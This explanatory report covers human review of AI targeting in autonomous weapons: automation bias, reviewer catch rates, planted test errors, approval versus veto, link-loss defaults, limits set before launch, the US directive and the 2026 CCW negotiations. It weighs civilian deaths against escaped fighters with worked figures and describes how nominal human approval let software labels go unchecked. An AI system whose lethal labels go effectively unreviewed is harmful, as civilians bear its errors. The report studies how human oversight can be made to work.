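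Researchers could run a fair test without endangering anyone by filming actors in a mock street, adding the software's real labels and giving soldiers a working stop button. To separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the labels, they would need to vary how long soldiers get to review the same footage, and run some trials without labels. They would also need to make the software's mistakes as rare as they are in use, which would require long sessions and many participants. If one label in 100 is wrong, a soldier who reviews 500 labels will see about five mistakes, too few to judge that soldier's performance reliably.

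## Measures meant to make human review work

Each measure in this section helps against some errors but not others. For example, hiding the software's label from a reviewer can stop him from copying it, but doesn't help him judge whose side a shopkeeper is on. Most of the measures also require more time or staff, or lead to more missed fighters.

The examples again use the street where the software flags an average of 4.5 fighters and 4.75 civilians. A hypothetical reviewer approves every real fighter and, like the West Point cadets, catches about 69% of the wrong flags. That leaves an average of about 1.5 civilians approved for attack.

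### Judging before seeing the label

The reviewer could look at the unmarked picture and record his own answer before he sees the label "rifle". The experiments on advice partly support this. Holbrook and colleagues' participants answered first but could not check the picture again. They mostly deferred to the robot, though less often if they had answered "civilian". Neither Holbrook's group nor Kahn's ran the same task with the label visible from the start, so their results do not show how much the order matters.

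A stricter rule would make the first answer binding, so the attack stops if the reviewer says "civilian". The cadets were right 77% of the time in practice rounds without advice. At that rate, the reviewer would reject 77% of the wrong flags and leave about 1.1 civilians instead of 1.5. But a reviewer who was no better at recognising fighters would also reject the flags on 23% of them, or about one of the 4.5.

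Hiding the software's label from the reviewer does little if he sees only flagged people, because he then knows what the software concluded about each of them. The army would have to mix in unflagged people, and adding one for every flagged person would double the number of pictures he has to judge. This is feasible when reviewing a target list, but not in the last five seconds of a drone's approach.

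### Showing how reliable the software is

UNIDIR's *Human–Machine Interfaces* (2022), a report from the UN's disarmament research institute, describes the interface as the physical link between the operator and the weapon. The operator uses the interface to monitor the system and can deactivate or override the system through it. The interface can also show the operator how far to trust the software.

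The confidence score is the easiest number to show reviewers, but it can be badly wrong in an unfamiliar place. Local precision, the share of people recently flagged in that district who turned out to be fighters, would be more useful. A reviewer who sees that only one flagged person in seven was a fighter has reason to doubt each label, whatever its confidence score.

Such information helped people use the rifle-mounted identification aid that Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested. The information also influenced the cadets but had little effect on the public, so the same display may help only trained reviewers.

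The army would first have to find out who the flagged people were. If investigators traced 20 of them and found ten fighters, the true share of fighters among everyone flagged could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. By the time they had traced enough people for a precise figure, the market might have reopened or the armed group might have left.

### Explaining the label

Software can also show the reason for a label, for instance by highlighting the pixels that contributed most to it. In the plumber's case, it would highlight the dark line on his shoulder. The reviewer would learn that the label depends on the line but still could not tell whether the line is a rifle, and the highlighting might make the label look better supported than it is.

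Explanations are more promising for target lists because they can give the reviewer a premise to check. If the file gives "uses a known militant's phone" as the reason for a high score, the reviewer knows to find out who has the phone now. If the reason is "listed as a military site, last checked seven years ago", the reviewer knows to look for a newer picture. The experiment by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman supports this approach, since faulty automation did less harm when it organised information than when it recommended a choice. But these checks take time, and an officer with 20 seconds for each name cannot trace a phone, however clear the explanation.

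### A second sensor or reviewer

If a second reviewer were as accurate as the first and their mistakes were independent, the number of civilians approved for attack would fall from 1.5 to about 0.5. If their mistakes had a correlation of 0.5, which is plausible when both look at the same blurred picture, the number would fall only to about 1.0. A second reviewer may also reject real fighters. If each reviewer independently rejected one in ten, they would both approve only about 3.6 of the 4.5 fighters.

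A second source of information helps most if it fails for different reasons than the first. A colour camera may show that a warm shape in a thermal image is a stove, and a patrol can ask a neighbour about a shopkeeper. But two cameras on the same drone share its viewing angle and radio link, so they can still fail together.

The second reviewer should not see the first one's verdict. They also need the power to stop the attack themselves, so that their warning cannot get lost as the analysts' warnings did in Uruzgan.

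### Planting errors

Reviewers tend to miss rare mistakes, so an army could add deliberate mistakes to the targets they review, such as footage of an actor holding a pipe who is labeled on screen as a fighter. Airports do something similar when they add images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

In the earlier example with 1,000 flagged people, ten of them wrongly, the reviewer approved three civilians for attack. Adding 100 planted errors would make 10% of the flags wrong. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner measured a 16% miss rate at that frequency, so he would approve an average of 1.6 of the ten civilians. To make half of the flags wrong, the army would have to plant 980 errors, which would nearly double his work and reduce that average to 0.7. These miss rates may not hold in urban fighting, and a reviewer who expects many errors may also reject more real fighters.

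Planted errors also let an army measure how often its reviewers catch mistakes. If a reviewer catches 84 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 76% and 90%. Reviewers see too few real mistakes for such a precise estimate. But the planted errors have to resemble the real ones. Someone who spots every pipe mistaken for a weapon may still approve an attack on a dentist's office, so staff who check target lists need planted files with an outdated address or a phone that has changed owners.

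Laurent Gisel, a senior ICRC lawyer, told Gault (*AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War*, 2026) that people trust machines more when they are tired, stressed or hurried. Experiments on hurry have had conflicting results, so he is more certain than the evidence allows. His concern is still a good reason to test reviewers at the end of a night shift as well as at the start.

Exercises that use fake attacks should be run in a simulator or in a queue of targets awaiting approval, because a supervisor who spends three seconds stopping a fake attack may be too late to stop a real one.

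### Approval instead of a veto

In the five-second example, the supervisor was too late in 46% of cases. Those attacks go ahead if the weapon fires unless he vetoes it, but not if it must wait for his approval. The table combines this 46% with the 69% catch rate, on the assumption that he is equally likely to be late whether the label is right or wrong.

| Arrangement | Fighters attacked | Civilians attacked | Share of those attacked who are fighters |
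|---|---|---|---|
| Veto, too late in 46% of cases | 4.5 | 3.0 | 60% |
| Approval, too late in 46% of cases | 2.4 | 0.8 | 75% |
| Either one, with enough time | 4.5 | 1.5 | 75% |

When time is short, requiring a supervisor's approval instead of giving him a veto saves about two civilians and lets about two fighters escape. With enough time, the two arrangements give the same result in theory. In practice, a veto also depends on the supervisor noticing that he has a decision to make, while a request for approval prompts him to make it.

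But an officer can approve a target without looking at it. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy, a Swiss foundation, warned states about "nominal human control" in its *General statement* (2024) to the UN talks on autonomous weapons. The Israeli officer who approved the names Lavender generated was formally in the loop, but he said he added only a stamp of approval.

How much human control a weapon needs also depends on its target. In 2019 iPRAW, an international panel of researchers on autonomous weapons, compared two uses of the same technology. Good design and continued supervision may give enough control when a system fires at incoming munitions, but before it fires back at the place they came from, a person must understand the situation there and make a legal judgement. In a city, that place may be the roof of a family's home.

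### When time runs out or the link fails

A weapon that needs an operator's approval can still kill the wrong person if the approval is old. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 14 metres in ten seconds, enough to reach a crowd or disappear behind another pedestrian. An army could make each approval expire after a few seconds, so that the weapon cannot attack after that unless the operator renews it.

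A military could also program the drone to break off whenever it loses its link to the operator. Suppose jamming cuts the link in 40 of 100 attacks, and one target in ten is a civilian. Breaking off would spare four civilians and let 36 fighters escape. This is worth doing, by the rule from the section on error rates, if killing a civilian is more than nine times as bad as missing a fighter.

Breaking off an attack can also be dangerous, because a drone with a live warhead still has to come down somewhere. In Zaporizhzhia, the Molniya killed people short of its destination. The default must therefore be to make the warhead safe as well as call off the attack, and the drone must be able to do both without a signal from the operator.

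### Limits set before launch

UNIDIR describes three ways to control an autonomous weapon: through its settings, the environment where people use it, and human interaction with it during use. The first two operate before launch. A 2023 UN expert report called for limits on the types of target and on the duration and scope of operations, as well as training for operators (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*, 2023).

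The ICRC would let autonomous weapons attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) explains why with the example of a civilian bus, which becomes a lawful target while an army uses it to carry soldiers but may return to civilian service before the weapon strikes. A tank remains a military object. The restriction would also have ruled out the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia as a target, but it would not protect people living next to a tank.

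The ICRC also wants a ban on autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians or on wounded and surrendering fighters. The ban would protect every civilian in the example street from the weapon, since it could attack none of the 100 people there. It also could not attack the five fighters, so the army would need another way to deal with them.

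A limit on area reduces mistakes because the software makes more of them when more people are in view. In a market with one person for every four square metres, a circle with a radius of 10 metres holds about 79 people. If all of them are civilians, software with a 5% false alarm rate wrongly flags about four. A circle with a radius of 50 metres holds about 1,960 people, and the software flags about 98. However, a drone that has lost its satellite signal may misjudge its position and apply the limit to the wrong street.

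Time limits restrict how outdated the planner's information can become. If there is a 2% chance each minute that a civilian enters an area that was empty at launch, the chance that one has entered rises to 18% after ten minutes and 70% after an hour. A cap on the number of attacks limits the harm if other safeguards fail. At a precision of 49%, about half of attacks hit a civilian, but a weapon limited to one attack cannot go on to kill the other civilians it has flagged.

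The most restrictive rule is to keep these weapons out of places where civilians are concentrated. They could still be used in a district if its residents have actually left. The reported test near Bakhmut was based on the assumption that residents had left.

All these limits move human judgement from the last few seconds to the hours or days before launch. Planners then have time to compare old and new images, ask a lawyer, check when markets are held, and decide whether the available weapon suits the place. But they have to judge a type of target in a type of place, because they don't know who will be there. They can't foresee that a family will return for its documents, that a fighter will surrender, or that shelling two streets away will drive a crowd into the area. People can also use this time badly, as the strike on the Minab school showed.

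### The military objection

*Meaningful human control* has long been a popular term for the control people should keep over autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that the concept is based on machines with little autonomy and leads people to micromanage them. Soldiers work with narrow bandwidth, delays and intermittent signals, so a weapon that needs repeated approval may be useless when they need it most. They propose instead that a commander exercise "meaningful human command" over a machine much as he would over a junior officer, setting the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and leaving the execution to the subordinate. Western armies call this approach "mission command" when they apply it to soldiers, and it goes back some 150 years to the Prussian army.

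Delaying an attack can certainly get people killed. If a rifleman fires one aimed shot at a patrol every five seconds, with a 3% chance of hitting someone each time, a drone operator who takes 20 seconds longer to approve the attack gives him four more shots and about an 11% chance of hitting a soldier. The delay is worth that risk if it removes a one in four chance of killing a civilian by mistake, but not if it removes only a one in fifty chance, unless a civilian's death counts for several times as much as a soldier's injury. To test the objection fairly, researchers would therefore have to count both the soldiers hit while operators were deciding and the civilians saved by the delay.

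The comparison with a junior officer works less well in a crowded street. Mission command depends on subordinates who notice when an order no longer fits the situation. A lieutenant sent to clear a "military" building will stop if he finds a classroom, even if nobody mentioned schools. Hepworth and colleagues themselves answer "yes and no" on whether machines can meet several of the principles of mission command. If a machine can't notice that an order no longer fits, their model relies mainly on the limits the commander sets beforehand.

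The objection that human review takes too long is strongest for missile defence and for patrols already under fire. It is much weaker when an army attacks a man on a target list, because the attack can usually wait a day.

### What the Pentagon's directive requires

DoDD 3000.09, the American directive on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not fix a level or require a person to approve each target. Such a requirement would forbid the autonomous weapons that the directive defines and regulates. A commander can therefore exercise judgement before launch, by choosing the weapon, the place and the limits.

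The phrase is flexible enough to suit both a ship's gun and a drone over a street, but it doesn't guarantee a supervisor a minimum amount of time or any source of information. An army could comply with it even if its supervisors could never veto an attack in time.

A review that the White House ordered in 2026 may change the wording. A draft paper by Lundgren and Wood, dated 3 November 2026, still takes the Pentagon's definition from the 2023 version. Gault reports that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth has also announced Project Meridian, an initiative to guide future autonomous weapons, whose leaders include Elon Musk and the arms manufacturer Palmer Luckey.

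### The Geneva text of September 2026

States discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty restricting weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. On 4 September 2026, after three years of work, a group of government experts adopted a report with elements for a possible agreement.

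The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the report the following week at a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an unofficial automatic transcript. He said the report requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict, and specifies how people are to exercise them. It also covers accountability and a "broad range of risk mitigation measures". According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report includes restrictions on systems that cannot comply with the law.

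The text was stronger in earlier drafts. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists drafts from December 2025, June, July and 3 September. The table compares some of their contents with the outcome.

| Subject | Earlier drafts | By the adoption of the report |
|---|---|---|
| The human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" across the weapon's life (December) | "Control and human judgment", in Türkiye's words and the chair's |
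| Knowledge of the weapon | Commanders and operators understand its capabilities and limits (December) | Its use and anticipated effects "can be understood" |
| Performance | Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable (July) | References removed |
| Permitted targets | Only military objectives by nature (December) | Already gone from the July draft |
| Design and development | Covered | References removed |

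The first row, from the December draft of CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), shows a change in word order. In "human judgement and control", the word "human" can apply to both nouns. In "control and human judgment", a state could argue that "human" applies only to the judgement and that software may provide the control.

The change in the second row matters more for reviewers. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), In den Bosch explained on 3 September that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the text would instead ensure that the weapon can be understood. That is reasonable, because no state can guarantee what an operator understands. But an army could claim to meet the new standard by providing a good manual, even if its operators never read it. The December draft included provisions for realistic testing and for training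 operators and everyone in the chain of command.

The drafts also dealt with automation bias. In March, Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, had called it a threat to meaningful human control. During the September session, one delegation stressed the provisions on "unintentional bias and the automation bias", according to a United Nations transcript. The chair did not single out automation bias when he presented the adopted report. A general duty to reduce it would do little unless armies also measured it, for instance by planting errors for reviewers to catch.

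Human Rights Watch attributes the weakening to Russia, the United States and some other states, which insisted on changing provisions that had wide support. It adds that the final version omits ethical considerations and covers only international humanitarian law, whereas earlier drafts covered all international law. Austria complained at the later meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Even before those changes, Switzerland had called the draft of 3 September a "minimum substantive basis" and warned against diluting it further.

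The wording that everyone accepted is still somewhat ambiguous. Before the adoption, Türkiye declared that references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and do not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use, according to a United Nations transcript. On that reading, limits set before launch could be enough. Other delegations wanted more, and one argued that human control is also necessary to determine who is legally responsible for a war crime, according to another United Nations transcript.

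The chair did settle one question that the Pentagon's directive leaves open. The report's description of autonomous weapons excludes some weapons if people have chosen a "specific group of targets". He recorded that this means a group determined by the people planning or carrying out the attack, such as a particular formation. If they choose only a class of targets and the weapon selects which members to attack, it still counts as autonomous. An operator has therefore chosen a specific group by selecting the five armed men on the corner, but not by selecting "armed men in this district". The chair's statement does not cover the case where the five men then scatter into the market.

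### Two more years

The CCW's review conference took up the report in November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that states begin negotiating rules, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Early on 21 November, the conference agreed on a weaker commitment for states to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reports that the agreement leaves open whether future measures will be legally binding.

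The conference president said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. A News reports that the government experts will recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol. Because the experts work by consensus, a state that opposes a binding protocol can block that recommendation too.

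Russia was the firmest opponent. At the September preparatory meeting, it said that existing law fully covers these weapons and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It called human control important but wanted each state to decide the "forms and methods" of that control. It also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm the law is meant to prevent. In November, its objections to the rules of procedure forced the conference to cancel some formal meetings, according to Cyprus Mail.

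The United States also opposed binding rules but seems to have been more cooperative than Russia. Diplomats saw its delegates as looking for a compromise and accused Russia of deliberate obstruction, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian's coverage. In 2025 the United States had voted against a UN resolution on military AI, after supporting a similar one the year before. It said the resolution risked starting down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Antena 3 also lists South Korea, Japan, Türkiye, Britain, France and Germany among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement, though it describes European and NATO states generally as open to a new protocol.

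The ICRC regretted the outcome and again demanded a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots wants a similar ban that also covers weapons people cannot meaningfully control. The UN human rights office warned that weapons targeting people could spread to armed groups and criminals unless states prohibit them.

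Treaty supporters are in the majority, but the count depends on what they are counted as supporting. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. In November, Cyprus Mail counted around 100 in favour of binding rules. The ICRC cites a UN General Assembly committee resolution in which 163 states called for negotiations on an "instrument", which need not be binding.

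Some observers and former military officials told Cyprus Mail that states should be ready to work outside the CCW, as they did when they banned cluster munitions in 2008. A separate treaty could include the ICRC's limits on targets without Russia's consent. It would not bind states that refused to join, which might include those most likely to use these weapons in cities.
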